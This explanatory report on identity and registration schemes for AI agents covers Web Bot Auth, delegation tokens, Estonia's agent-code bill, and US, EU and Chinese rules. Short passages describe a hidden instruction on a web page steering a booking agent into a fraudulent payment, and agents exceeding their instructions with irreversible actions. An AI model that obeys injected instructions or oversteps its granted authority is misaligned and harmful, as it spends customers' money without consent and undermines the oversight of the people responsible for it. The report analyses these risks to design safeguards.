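Several large companies have adopted Web Bot Auth, most of them only partly. According to Rijo, Cloudflare checks signatures across its network and requires operators to register their key files before it treats their traffic as verified. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs its requests. Visa and Mastercard based their agent payment schemes, which Cloudflare helped to build in October 2025, on Web Bot Auth.

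Google's *Authenticate requests with Web Bot Auth (experimental)* describes a more cautious approach. Google signs only some requests from some of its agents, and advises websites to keep checking network addresses and the names that visitors give for themselves. Meta appears to be at an earlier stage. According to *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test* (Rijo, 2026), Jérôme Segura of the bot-detection company DataDome noticed signatures on requests from Meta's personal agent, Muse, from about 12 October 2026. Meta had not announced the change, and Segura saw only a "relatively small number" of signed requests. A website that blocked every unsigned agent today would turn away much of Google's and Meta's legitimate traffic.

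The signature may also belong to the wrong company for a regulator's purposes. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, runs a browser for its customers' agents as part of its Bedrock AgentCore service. AWS's *Reducing CAPTCHAs with Web Bot Auth* explains that the customer has to switch signing on, and that the signature confirms the request came from AgentCore. If Example Travel used this browser, the hotel would learn that it was dealing with an Amazon service and would have to ask Amazon which customer was responsible. Amazon plans to introduce keys for individual customers, according to Rijo's explainer. Cloudflare's *The age of agents* describes a similar arrangement, in which the hosting platform signs for all the agents that its individual users direct.

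When thousands of people share one signed agent, a website that blocks a single abusive user may block everyone who uses the agent. In November 2026 Cloudflare introduced a Hashed User ID, which lets a site act against one account behind a shared agent. It also announced a coalition of unnamed members on "Trusted Agent Delegation" that will take proposals to standards bodies, according to *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (Rijo, 2026).

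### Who vouches for the key

A signature proves that someone holds a particular key. The hotel also needs a reason to believe that the key belongs to Example Travel, and there are three main ways to provide one.

| Basis for trust | What the key is tied to | What a fraudster needs | Path to a responsible person |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company vouches for its agents | A web domain and, through the registry, a company | A domain and a convincing false company | Direct, if registry staff have checked the company |
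| Hardware | One security chip or smart card | One device for each identity | Only if someone records the owner |
| Blockchain | An account on a shared ledger | A new account | Only if someone links the account to a person |

Web Bot Auth relies on companies to vouch for their own agents. Whoever controls the domain decides which keys to list there, and the encrypted connection confirms that the hotel has reached that domain. This costs little and works with existing websites. But a fraudster can buy a domain name similar to Example Travel's, so registry staff have to check that the domain belongs to the company. A thief who steals one key could also impersonate every instance the company runs.

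In *Agent Identity Registry System*, Drake (2026) proposes tying identities to hardware instead. Many computers contain a security chip with a unique key that software can't extract and the chip's manufacturer has certified. A registrar would issue a permanent identity to an agent that proved it had access to such a chip. A fraudster who wanted a thousand identities at the highest level of trust would therefore need a thousand devices. Agents without suitable hardware could still register, but at a lower level of trust. As with internet domain names, one body would set policy, registry operators would keep the databases, and competing registrars would deal with applicants.

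Drake's document is an individual proposal that the IETF has not adopted, and he works for 1id.com, a company that has implemented it. The April 2026 version also works poorly for cloud agents. Ten thousand instances of the booking agent might share a few servers and move between them during the day, so a chip's key would identify a machine but not an instance. A bigger problem for a regulator is that the proposal allows for a human operator but doesn't require one, so an agent could hold a permanent, verified identity with nobody to answer for it. Hardware is more useful for protecting Example Travel's private key, because a thief can't copy a key that never leaves the chip.

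A blockchain is a ledger that many computers maintain together, so no single company can quietly alter it. Registries that follow ERC-8004, which began as a 2025 proposal for the Ethereum blockchain, give each agent an entry that its owner's account controls and that links to a file describing the agent. The survey *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks* (2026) sees the benefit mainly where agents from several organisations work together. Each organisation might correctly approve its own step, yet nobody could confirm that the whole sequence stayed within the customer's original permission. A shared ledger could record that permission and any revocation of it. The survey treats such records as a supplement because they don't show whether an action makes sense for the task.

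A blockchain also doesn't check whether the first entry is true, so if a fraudster registers an agent as "Example Travel", the ledger will preserve the false name. For an accountability registry, the best starting point is a company whose identity has been checked, because it leads to someone who can stop the agent and pay for the damage. A blockchain makes more sense when the parties can't agree on who should keep the registry.

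### Proving that the customer gave permission

An airline may know that a request came from Example Travel's agent without knowing whether any customer wanted the ticket. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to check that the visitor is an AI agent, that it acts for a particular person, and that this person has permitted the action. It adapts OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, two standards that people already use when they let an app read their calendar or when they sign in to one website with an account from another.

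Their method uses tokens, which are small signed files. The customer who is going to Lisbon signs in with an identity provider, which issues a token that identifies her. She or Example Travel registers the agent with the same provider, possibly in the background, and a second token describes the agent. She then signs a delegation token that refers to both and sets limits, such as one flight to Lisbon, arriving by Tuesday, for no more than 300 euros. The delegation token also has an expiry date and can include an address for checking whether she has withdrawn it. The airline verifies all of this before it sells the ticket.

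The main benefit of a delegation token is that it lets the airline see the agent's limits. Example Travel can already cap spending inside its own harness, but the airline doesn't know about that cap. With the token, the airline could refuse to sell a 900-euro ticket even if a malicious web page had led the agent to try to buy it.

Writing the limits is harder than signing them. South and colleagues distinguish between limits on tasks ("book a flight to Lisbon") and limits on resources ("use this card, up to 300 euros"). Ordinary software can reliably enforce a limit on a card, but it can't easily decide whether an overnight stop in Madrid is part of getting to Lisbon. An AI model can interpret the customer's own words, but South and colleagues consider that too unreliable to be the only safeguard. They suggest that a model draft precise rules from the instructions for the customer to approve.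 When approval requests are frequent, though, people start to click "yes" without reading.

Existing systems often skip the delegation step. *AI Identity* (2026) describes two common shortcuts. The agent uses the customer's login token, so the airline can't distinguish her actions from the agent's, or it uses a permanent key with very broad access. The paper reported in April that no widely deployed token could carry a verifiable chain of delegations. It also cited the US National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence, part of the standards agency NIST, whose work on software and AI identity had identified the lack of a standard format as a barrier to business adoption.

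### When the agent hands work to another agent

Suppose the booking agent asks another company's agent to reserve a seat. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) explains how the link to the customer can disappear. The booking agent passes on only a partial summary of the task. The seat agent then contacts the airline with a credential that identifies its own software but not the customer. The airline can confirm who sent the request but can't connect it to anything the customer approved.

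Web Bot Auth doesn't solve this problem, because Meunier and Major leave delegation for separate work. In one of their examples, Alice's agent uses a remote browser, and both sign the request. The website can tell that the browser forwarded a request signed by the agent, but not whether the agent authorised the browser to act.

Several proposals would have each agent pass on a signed permission that is no broader than its own. The booking agent may pay up to 300 euros, so it could let the seat agent reserve a seat and pay up to 20 euros. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025) would require the recipient to validate the whole chain of permissions and would let it reject chains that are too long. *AGENTCAP* (2026) describes software that works back from the last agent to the original permission, checking at each link that the signature is valid, the permission didn't grow and nobody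 has revoked it. The software never relies on an earlier result, so if the customer cancelled her trip at noon, the seat agent's permission would fail at the next check, even if nobody had told the seat agent's company.

Revocation is harder when several customers share the seat agent, because one customer's cancellation shouldn't stop it from working for the rest. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes VERA, a system that revokes individual links between agents. A shared agent keeps its access as long as at least one independent chain of permission remains valid.

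A thief who stole the seat company's key could also invent a link by creating a record in which the booking agent asks for fifty seats. *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) compares three designs for such records. In two of them, only the company that receives the work has to authorise the link, so the stolen key would be enough. The third resists this attack because the company that hands over the work must also sign. That takes extra coordination, but it is worthwhile for payments, since Example Travel could show that it never signed the request.

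These designs are early, and *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* describes their agreement as an intuition shared by a few sources, not a settled consensus. Nobody has yet found a way to describe a task precisely enough for software to enforce and simply enough for a customer to understand.

### Genuine signatures on harmful actions

A valid signature would not have prevented the hidden-instruction fraud of 14 August, because the harness would have signed the payment with the real key. The registry entry was active, and the customer had agreed to pay for a room. *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* notes that a hidden instruction can change an agent's behaviour after an authorisation check has succeeded. A delegation token that named the hotel's bank account would have stopped this payment, but the customer would have had to know the account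 in advance.

A signature also doesn't show that an agent is safe. The booking agent's signature would be just as valid if the agent had made 100 wrong payments in its October test instead of 4. Chan and colleagues suggest that a trusted auditor could search a running instance's history for malicious instructions and add a certificate to the instance's ID. The auditor would then see everything the customer had told the agent. Chan and colleagues also offer a more private alternative, in which the auditor tests the running instance and attaches the results.

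Someone who steals Example Travel's private key can produce signatures that no hotel can distinguish from the company's own. An investigator therefore has to compare the signed request with the company's log to find out what happened. A matching session would show what the customer asked for and which web pages the agent had read. If there is no matching session, someone may have stolen the key, or Example Travel may have lost or deleted the record.

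## Registration duties in law and in proposed law

A hotel can trace a signature to a registry entry only if the deployer has registered, and in December 2026 Example Travel would have little legal reason to register. Governments have passed or proposed several registration schemes relevant to agents. One registers people, and others register products, algorithms or companies. None would produce a full entry for the booking agent, listing its deployer, model, permissions, incidents and shutdown contact.

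### Estonia's agent code

Estonia has gone furthest towards a state register designed for agents. On 17 June 2026 Prime Minister Kristen Michal backed a proposal from his AI advisory board for "AI ID codes". According to the Estonian Government's *Estonia to become first country to create digital identities for AI agents* (2026), the codes would let an agent act for a person, a company or an organisation within limits that others could verify. One agent might be allowed only to view data, another to prepare a document, and a third to spend up to a fixed sum. The government wanted people to be able to use an AI assistant without giving it access to all their rights, services and data.

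Luukas Ilves, formerly the Estonian government's chief information officer, disagreed with some newspapers' reading that this would give software legal rights. *Built for Delegation* (Ilves, 2026) presents the plan as a modest extension of what Estonians already do. Every resident has an eleven-digit personal code, which state registries, banks and pharmacies all use to refer to that person. The code is not secret, but nobody can do anything with it without the person's identity card or phone credential and its passcodes.

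Estonians also delegate tasks to each other online. An accountant files a company's taxes under her own identity, using rights the company has granted her. Ilves counted more than 191 separate permissions he could grant for tax and customs reporting alone. The tax office can tell that the accountant isn't the owner, what she may do and when her authority ends. If the owner gives the same job to a software agent, the agent has no identity of its own in the system, and the tax office sees only the owner.

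The design under discussion in August was a second code linked to the person's own. It would have the same format but probably begin with a 9, and the state would keep it in a separate register. Permissions would attach to it much as they attach to the accountant. The code would not stand for a particular agent. Ilves cites Taavi Kotka's point that one person might run dozens of agents in dozens of versions on a single day, and needs one machine identity that they can all use. This would keep the register short, and the entry would stay correct when the owner changed software. But an investigator who traced a false booking to the code would learn only whose software made it, not which agent, model or version.

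By October the government had narrowed the plan. The first version would have let both individuals and companies register several agents, according to Daily Baltic's *Experts warn Estonia’s AI agent registration plan is dangerous* (2026), which summarises a report by the public broadcaster ERR. The narrower version would let only individuals register, with one agent each, and the government would assess the results before going further. The authorities could use the register to check whom an agent was acting for.

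For the hotel with false bookings, the restriction to individuals matters more than the limit of one. Example Travel couldn't register its booking agent. The customer going to Lisbon could register an agent she ran herself, and a complaint about it would then lead to her, the right person to ask whether anyone wanted the room. But if she was using a company's product, she couldn't repair the harness or warn other customers.

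### The objections and the cabinet's decision

Estonia's ministry of economic affairs allowed 12 days for comments on the draft law on AI agents. Деловые ведомости's *Министр экономики хочет ускорить принятие закона об ИИ-агентах, критики призывают к осторожности* (2026), from the country's Russian-language business newspaper, reported that practitioners, state bodies and lawyers had criticised the draft while other ministries kept quiet. No ministry had approved it by the deadline, and the State Chancellery was the only government body that had.

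The most detailed criticism came from Cybernetica, an IT company that helped design Estonia's digital state. Daily Baltic reports that the company sent 11 pages of comments. Cybernetica called the draft incomplete, contradictory and poorly prepared, warned that it could be dangerous if adopted unchanged, and advised the ministries not to approve it.

Arne Ansper, a development manager at the company, told ERR that registering an agent does not make it secure. It would have to prove who it acts for and sign documents as securely as people do with an Estonian identity card or its phone-based equivalents. If people gave broad authority to an agent with weaker protection, he argued, security would fall overall. For example, if a customer let her agent make payments and it kept its credentials in an unprotected file, a thief who copied the file could spend her money without her identity card.

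Liina Vahtras, the minister of economic affairs and industry, replied that the codes would help people distinguish themselves from machines acting in their name, and would not give AI agents identities of their own. Her examples included an agent that finds a cheaper flight, chooses a seat and pays with the user's credit card. She considered this a security risk that called for state regulation.

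Her reply answers the fear that Estonia was about to create artificial citizens, though it fits badly with the government's talk in June of "digital identities for AI agents". It doesn't answer Ansper. If the new code is no more secret than a personal code, anyone can type it, just as anyone can type EX-0417 into a booking form, so a website can't rely on the code without a credential linked to it. The code also doesn't help if the customer lets the agent log in as her, because the visit will then look like an ordinary one from a person.

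The cabinet approved the bill on 12 November 2026, but parliament still has to pass it. The bill would amend the Public Information Act to let people register a unique agent code, as Teige reports. Registration would be optional, so running an agent without a code would not breach a registration duty. According to Деловые ведомости's *Правительство одобрило создание кода для ИИ-агентов, вызвавшее критику* (2026), the bill's stated aims are to show clearly whether a person or an agent performed an action, and to ensure that agents' actions are safe, controllable and linked to a specific person. Supporters called the plan bold, while critics called it a publicity stunt.

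A separate state project may supply some of what Cybernetica found missing. *Reason Reserve / Aruait*, from the Estonian Information System Authority (RIA), describes a publicly funded trial with a budget of one million euros. The project team plans to test one public service from start to finish to learn how agents cooperate, how the service checks their permissions, what evidence their actions leave and which steps need a person's approval or signature. The project runs from May 2026 to April 2028, so if parliament passes the bill quickly, people could be registering agents long before the trial ends.

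### Bills in the United States Congress

The main American proposals use registration for other purposes. Senator Warner's Artificial Intelligence Access, Gatekeeper Exchange and Nondiscriminatory Transfer Act, or AI AGENT Act, would create a federal registry of trusted agents. CBS News quotes Warner as saying that consumers "deserve a real choice in the marketplace" and that agents must be accountable to the people they serve. He also wants agents to behave like fiduciaries, who must legally put a client's interests ahead of their own. Under such a duty, a booking agent couldn't recommend a worse hotel in exchange for a commission.

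Sabin (2026), in *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach*, adds that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, would set up independent bodies to vet the companies that sell agents and assess their security practices. A registry of trusted agents is therefore closer to a list of approved suppliers than to a register of all agents in use. It could help a customer choose a safe product, but it would be less useful to a hotel trying to trace false bookings, because the agents most likely to cause trouble would be missing.

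The bill's status is slightly unclear. In June CBS News described it as a draft, and Warner's office called it a discussion draft. In September Sabin wrote that Warner had introduced it. Either way, it was a proposal and imposed no duties.

The Stop Rogue AI Act, a bill by Representatives Gottheimer and Lawler, would give the standards agency NIST a year to publish standards for deploying agents securely. The standards would cover how an organisation verifies what its agents do, tests their security and reliability, and keeps logs that nobody can alter unnoticed. Companies would also maintain a "continuous, machine-readable inventory of all AI agents" (quoted in Sabin).

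Such an inventory would be a private registry. Example Travel's security staff could use it to find every agent with a faulty harness, and it would probably include more about each agent than a public register, but the hotel couldn't search it. Gottheimer said that the bill should help companies identify the agents on their networks and "know exactly who's behind them". An inventory does that only for a company's own agents. To identify a visiting agent, a company would need access to someone else's inventory or to a registry that several companies shared.

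The standards would be voluntary for most organisations. The bill would push federal contractors to meet them when bidding for new work, and CISA, the government's cybersecurity agency, would make sure that civilian federal agencies applied them. Using contracts avoids the need for a new regulator with powers over every business, but the standards' reach would depend on how many deployers want government work. A travel company that sells to tourists, for example, may have no federal contracts.

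Palo Alto Networks, GoDaddy, Infoblox and two advocacy groups support the bill. The three companies sell security products or internet services and could gain customers from new standards, but their support shows that some of the industry considers an inventory practical. But Sabin notes that other AI bills have made little progress in this session of Congress, and that US officials were urging G20 countries in the same week to regulate AI lightly.

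Another House bill, by Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would let the Department of Homeland Security order leading AI companies to slow or shut down models that it considers too dangerous. Few companies make these models, so officials would have little need for a register to identify the company responsible. They would be more likely to need one to stop a single travel company's agent, since thousands of companies may run similar agents.

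New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, covers frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models. Its register lists companies, not agents. A regulator could use it to find Example Models, if that firm was large enough to qualify, and ask about a fault in Model M, but the register would contain nothing about Example Travel.

### The European Union's database

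Under Article 49 of the AI Act, a provider must register itself and its system in an EU database before selling or starting to use a high-risk system of a kind listed in Annex III. A provider is the organisation that develops a system, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name. Annex III covers areas such as hiring, credit assessment, education, border control and the courts. Failure to register can lead to a fine of up to 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide turnover.

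The entry gives the provider's name and contact details, the system's trade name, its intended purpose, a short description of its data and operating logic, and the countries where it is available. It also shows whether the system is still on the market or the provider has recalled it. Anyone can read most entries, but those for policing, migration and border control systems go into a restricted section, and those for critical infrastructure systems go into national registers.

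Many agents fall outside the database because the duty to register depends on what a system is for. Booking flights is not a listed purpose, so Example Travel would have nothing to register. A general-purpose agent that writes code, sends emails and edits files also has no listed purpose unless someone assigns it one.

Under Article 25 of the EU AI Act, a company that changes an AI system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties, including registration. A business that switched its agent from answering sales enquiries to screening job applications would therefore have to register it, but the employee who changed the agent's instructions might not know about the Act.

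Another gap is that private companies generally need not register their use of a listed system, although public authorities must. If a hundred firms screened job applicants with the same agent, the database would list its provider once and none of the firms. An applicant who suspected bias could look up the agent but couldn't learn from the database which employers used it. The entry also has no field for individual instances, and it describes the system far less exactly than a list of model and harness versions would.

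A provider may conclude that a system for one of the listed uses poses no significant risk, for example because it only performs a narrow preparatory task. Under the 2024 text, it must still register the system and state the ground for its conclusion. Regulators can then look for providers that exempt themselves too readily. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed dropping this registration requirement as part of a wider simplification of digital rules.

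In the same proposal, the Commission proposed to postpone these duties for the listed uses from the Act's original date of 2 August 2026 until standards were ready, and to 2 December 2027 at the latest. A provider planning its registration should check the amended text for the date that now applies.

### China, Singapore and South Korea

Since March 2022, before agents were in wide use, China has required companies to file details of certain algorithms used in services that could influence public opinion or mobilise the public. A 2023 measure extended the requirement to generative AI services of that kind. Within ten working days of launching a service, the company must submit its name, the form and field of the service, the type of algorithm and a self-assessment report. It must also display its filing number on its website or app. Failure to file can lead to a warning, a suspension or a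 fine of up to 100,000 yuan.

The displayed number is the most useful part for an agent registry to copy. Users can use it to look up the company in the published lists without knowing anything about the technology. But each filing covers an algorithm in a service, so the number would lead a complainant only to the company that runs the service. A website that the company's agent visits might never receive the number unless the agent presented it. The threshold also suits agents poorly, because a booking agent can waste a great deal of money without influencing public opinion.

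Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, published in January 2026 by the Infocomm Media Development Authority, is voluntary guidance and creates no public register. It advises organisations to limit what their agents can do and to keep people accountable for them. A company that followed it would still need an internal list of its agents to identify who was accountable for each one.

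South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It requires companies to tell users about certain uses of AI and sets extra duties for "high-impact" systems in fields such as health care and lending. Large foreign AI companies without an office in the country must appoint a local representative, who resembles the accountable person in a registry entry but acts for a whole company rather than one agent. The Act does not set up a register of agents.

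The table compares the four schemes in which somebody has to list, or could list, a system or agent.

| | Estonia's agent code | Stop Rogue AI Act | EU database | China's algorithm filing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Bill approved by cabinet on 12 November 2026 | Bill in Congress | In law since 2024; original start August 2026, with a proposed delay | In force since March 2022 |
| Who registers | An individual who uses an agent | Companies that deploy agents | Providers, and public authorities that use a system | Companies that run a covered service |
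| What one entry stands for | One person's agent | One agent in a company's inventory | One high-risk product | One algorithm in a service |
| Main contents | A code and its owner | For NIST's standards to settle | Provider, purpose, description, market status | Provider, type of service and algorithm, self-assessment |
| Who can read it | Authorities | The company itself | Anyone, with exceptions such as policing | Anyone, for the published part |
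| Result of not registering | None, because it is optional | A possible handicap in federal bids | Fines | Warning, suspension or fine |

### Two proposals from legal scholars

Of the government schemes, Estonia's would identify the user and the EU's identifies the provider, but neither identifies a business that deploys an ordinary commercial agent. Legal scholars have proposed filling this gap by treating an agent somewhat like a company, which must by law be registered and has named people behind it.

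Werbach's two-level scheme relies on an incentive to register. Standard registration would give deployers legal protections in return for disclosure. Company registration works similarly. Founders register willingly because it limits what they can lose if the business fails, and in exchange the public can find out who runs it.

If registration gives deployers generous protection from liability, a deployer might register a dangerous agent mainly to get that protection, and the injured hotel would know whom to blame but recover less money. If the protection is weak, few deployers will register. Without a record of the deployer, the basic level of registration might let investigators link two hundred bookings to one agent but not find out who deployed it.

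*Law at the Speed of AI* (November 2026) sets out a more ambitious design, the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA). Every AI system would enter a registry as a "legal object" tied to at least one identified legal person, meaning a human being or an organisation that a court can hold to account. Natasha Blycha and her co-writers want to close what they call the "legal attribution gap". Existing protocols can establish that an agent exists and had technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether anyone had the right to grant that permission. For example, an employee of Example Travel might connect the agent to the company's bank account without authority to commit the company's money. The signatures would all be valid, but the agent's transactions would still be open to legal dispute.

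AULA also attaches rules to each entry in a form that software can apply while the agent works. Some rules are simple, such as a payment limit. Others would apply the law in force at the time of a particular act. If a new consumer rule took effect at midnight, a booking acceptable on Monday evening might fail the check on Tuesday morning. The responsible person could also withdraw the agent's authority, which the paper calls a legal kill switch. The paper lists drafting among the limits of the design. It is already difficult for a customer to describe "a flight to Lisbon" precisely enough for a machine, and here somebody would have to do the same for whole areas of law.

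The paper also relies on negligence law. Courts generally ask whether the kind of harm was foreseeable, and published incidents have already shown agents exceeding their instructions and taking irreversible actions. This weakens a company's defence that nobody could have predicted what its agent did. The paper concludes that a responsible director could not approve an agent without some means of limiting its authority and withdrawing it. Pleading ignorance may not protect directors either. *Law at the Speed of AI* argues that unapproved use of agents is now so common inside companies that directors ought to know about the harm it can cause.

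Existing law can hold deployers responsible. In *Moffatt v Air Canada*, a 2024 Canadian case that the paper cites, the tribunal rejected the airline's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. The customer didn't need a registry to identify the deployer because he was on Air Canada's website. California didn't need one either when it sued OpenAI in November 2026 over the safeguards on its models. A registry is most useful when the injured party doesn't know whose agent it was, but a deployer who wants to stay hidden is the least likely to register.

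AULA argues that organisations should admit only registered agents, and it discusses registration as a condition of taking part in the economy. A fraudster would then have to register or find a business that didn't check. This gives the registry far more power than a directory has, because a mistaken suspension could stop a company from trading. The requirement would also keep out honest people who can't manage the paperwork. The paper leaves the registry's governance and the testing of the design in practice as open questions, and both would have to be settled before a government could safely make registration compulsory on these terms.

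The paper's definition of an agent also creates a problem of scale, because it includes agents created by other agents, even copies of their creator. Example Travel's search agents, which exist for a few seconds, would count. A law that borrowed this definition would need to let short-lived agents act under their parent agent's entry, or the registry would receive thousands of applications every minute.

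*Law at the Speed of AI* gives deployers two reasons to want registration. The first is insurance. Some lawyers favour strict liability for agents, under which a deployer would pay for damage even if it had taken every precaution. The paper warns that without a reliable way to trace actions and manage this risk, its size would discourage companies from using agents at all. An insurer is more likely to cover the booking agent if it can see the €2,000 limit and the record of past incidents. The second reason is ownership. Agents produce data and other valuable work, and a registered link between agent and owner could help a company prove what belongs to it.

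### A voluntary list or a duty

There is a good case for starting with a voluntary list. Nobody yet knows which fields investigators will use most, and a registry's managers can change a voluntary form quickly, whereas the EU has needed a legislative proposal just to move a date. Estonia's government has followed this reasoning by starting with one agent per person. A voluntary list also spares students and hobbyists, which was one reason Chan and colleagues opposed a universal requirement. It can work where owners benefit from being listed. For example, a business that wants websites to admit its agent has a reason to give its name and phone number.

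If registration is optional, a hotel that looks up an unfamiliar agent and finds no entry learns almost nothing, because the agent could belong to a criminal, a careless company or a respectable one that saw no benefit in joining. If the law requires agents of that kind to register, the missing entry is itself evidence of a breach. The hotel could refuse the agent, and a regulator could penalise the deployer without first proving that the agent did any damage.

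A registration duty can also require deployers to disclose unflattering facts. Deployers will volunteer a product's name and skills because customers look for those, but they have much less reason to volunteer that it made four wrong payments in a test. Staufer and colleagues found this pattern in public documents, where more than half of the safety fields were empty. The voluntary schemes in this section don't obviously fix this. Warner's registry would publish the result of vetting, which is useful to buyers, but an investigator may need the incidents and version numbers.

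A registration duty is worth its cost if accidents by identifiable businesses cause a large share of the harm. The strongest objection is that criminals will ignore the duty while honest businesses pay to comply, and this is true of the worst offenders. But the hotel's two hundred false bookings could as easily have come from a legitimate company whose harness broke after an update, and that company would have registered if the law had required it. No government has published figures on how much of the harm such accidents cause, which is a reason to collect incident reports from the start.

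A registration duty also has to apply to someone who can carry it out. Most individuals couldn't say which version of a model their assistant runs on, and fining them for getting it wrong would be unfair. A company that sells bookings can find out, and it has staff who can switch the agent off. It makes more sense to require registration from businesses whose agents can spend money or contact the public, and to leave it optional for individuals. Estonia's order is nearly the reverse, with individuals first and companies later. That order suits Estonia's aim of helping websites tell a citizen from her software, but it would do much less for a regulator who needs to reach the company behind ten thousand instances of an agent.

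Such a duty could require only the deployer's name, a working shutdown contact, the agent's permissions and the current versions of its model and harness, with a deadline for reporting changes. Test results and fuller descriptions could remain voluntary for low-risk agents, with an incentive like the one Werbach proposes. The law should also penalise false or outdated entries, because an unanswered phone number can be worse than a blank field if someone trying to stop an agent loses hours calling it.

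## Getting agents registered

A law can require Example Travel to register its booking agent, but no regulator has the staff to look for every agent that should be registered. Most deployers will register only if doing so benefits them or if staying unregistered causes them trouble.

### Who would register, and why

Example Travel wants hotels to accept bookings from its agent. A hotel that finds the agent in a registry knows whom to call if a booking goes wrong, so it has less reason to block the agent. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, compare this to ride-hailing, where some passengers would be afraid to get into a stranger's car if the company hadn't checked the driver's identity. They also note that an agent's ID is useful only if other parties recognise it. Few hotels will check a registry that lists few agents, so the first companies to register will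 gain little.

Careless deployers fail to register because they don't think of it, not because they object. An employee of the hotel chain who builds an agent in an afternoon to answer guests' emails may not know that it needs an entry. If she does register it, nobody will update the entry when she changes jobs. Fines do little to prevent these oversights. It would help more if the software registered the agent when she switched it on, as Microsoft's directory does for agents built with some of the company's tools, and if the entry expired unless somebody confirmed it.

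A hobbyist whose agent watches for concert tickets would gain little from registering it. Some hobbyists would register if it took only a minute, but others would refuse to put their names on any list.

Criminals will mostly stay out, but some will register through a shell company or use somebody else's entry. In "IDs for AI Systems", Chan and colleagues point out that an owner could lend out an ID, or use it to buy goods and pass them on, as an adult might buy alcohol for a minor. They think passing on goods would be difficult to track or prevent. They expect some owners to hesitate before lending an ID, because the borrower could do lasting damage to its reputation. That risk won't deter someone who registered an agent only to rent out the entry. A hotel should therefore treat an entry as a way to reach the deployer, not as evidence of trustworthiness.

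### Companies that can make registration matter

Almost every agent depends on other companies to run it or to complete its tasks. These companies can ask for an agent's registry number without inspecting the agent.

| Gatekeeper | What it could do | Agents it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Payment firm | Ask for an entry before approving a large payment by an agent | Agents that never pay, or that type in a customer's card number as a person would |
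| Website | Give registered agents faster or fuller access | Agents that pass for people |
| Model provider | Ask business customers for the entry of each agent that uses its model | Agents that run on downloaded weights or another provider's model |
| Cloud host | Create a draft entry when a customer launches an agent | Agents on home and office computers |

Payment firms are in the best position to get agents registered because they already check who their customers are and are regulated by governments. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments could require financial institutions to obtain IDs from AI systems that make large transactions. This would cover the booking agent but not an agent that sends spam or rejects job applicants.

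Websites deal with more kinds of agent but have less power over them. A hotel that turns away unregistered agents may lose their bookings to a competitor. If it offered a plugin (a ready-made connection for agents) that required an ID, it would also have to restrict the booking service itself because, as Chan and colleagues point out, anyone could write another plugin without that check. They also suggest that websites ask for an ID when a visitor fails a CAPTCHA, a test meant to tell people from software. They already saw this as a stopgap in 2024 because software was getting better at passing such tests.

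A few model providers could reach most commercial products, since nearly all the agents in Staufer and colleagues' index depend on GPT, Claude or Gemini. However, a provider that was the only one to require registration might lose customers to its rivals. It might also know only the travel company that pays for the model, not the hotel chain that licensed the agent. Similarly, a cloud host knows who rents the server but may not know what the software on it does.

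Gatekeepers have changed a whole industry's habits before. Websites gradually adopted HTTPS, the encrypted form of web connection, although no central authority enforced it. Chan and colleagues credit awareness of its security benefits and collective pressure from browsers, search engines and other organisations. Browsers warned visitors about sites without it, which gave site owners a reason to switch. Registering an agent would require more than getting a basic website certificate, which is free, automatic and doesn't require a name, because an accountability registry needs a responsible person and a phone number that somebody answers.

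### Refusing, slowing or shifting liability

Refusing unregistered agents would create the strongest incentive to register, but it would shut out hobbyists, small foreign companies and anyone whose application was stuck in a queue. Some deployers would also disguise their agents as people, because an unregistered agent that identified itself would be turned away. Services would then know less about their visitors than they did before they began refusing unregistered agents.

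A hotel could instead accept unregistered agents but limit how quickly they can book. If it allowed each one three bookings an hour, a faulty agent would need almost 67 hours to make two hundred false bookings, and somebody at the front desk would probably notice before then. The limit would barely inconvenience an honest customer, who rarely needs more than one room. But a fraudster could start a hundred copies of an agent and make three hundred bookings in the first hour, so the limit has to apply to something harder to copy, such as a payment card or a verified account.

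A legislature could also make the deployer of an unregistered agent liable for any damage the agent causes, even if the deployer took every reasonable precaution, while the deployer of a registered agent would be liable only for negligence. Honest people could keep using their agents without asking permission. But liability works only if the victim can find the deployer and the deployer has money. It may also come years after the damage, and it could ruin a small business that had only overlooked a form.

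Chan and colleagues would still let agents without IDs use services, which is the right default while registries are new and incomplete. A hotel that refused every unregistered agent in December 2026 would mostly turn away legitimate ones, since hardly any deployers have had a registry to join. Slowing unregistered agents down is enough for searches and small bookings. Refusing them makes sense for large payments, where one mistake is expensive and the payment firm already asks questions. Liability suits businesses best, because they can buy insurance.

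### Drone registration in the United States

The United States has kept a large register of another new technology, drones, for more than ten years. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) opened online registration for recreational drones in December 2015 and for commercial ones in April 2016. A single registration covers all of a hobbyist's drones, while a business must register each one and renew every three years. A later rule, Remote ID, has been fully enforced since March 2024 and requires most registered drones to broadcast their identity and location by radio. The broadcast identifies a drone in roughly the way a signed request identifies an agent.

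By the end of 2025, the FAA had recorded more than 1.66 million recreational drone registrations since the scheme began and had 424,516 commercial drones on its current list. But in 2025 an average of 4,782 new hobbyists registered each month, while 7,689 recreational registrations expired or were cancelled. The FAA thinks people who took up the hobby during the pandemic are losing interest, but a lapsed registration doesn't show whether the owner has stopped flying or only stopped renewing. The agency's estimates of the active recreational fleet range from 0.41 million to 1.93 million drones, so it can't say with confidence what share of them the register covers.

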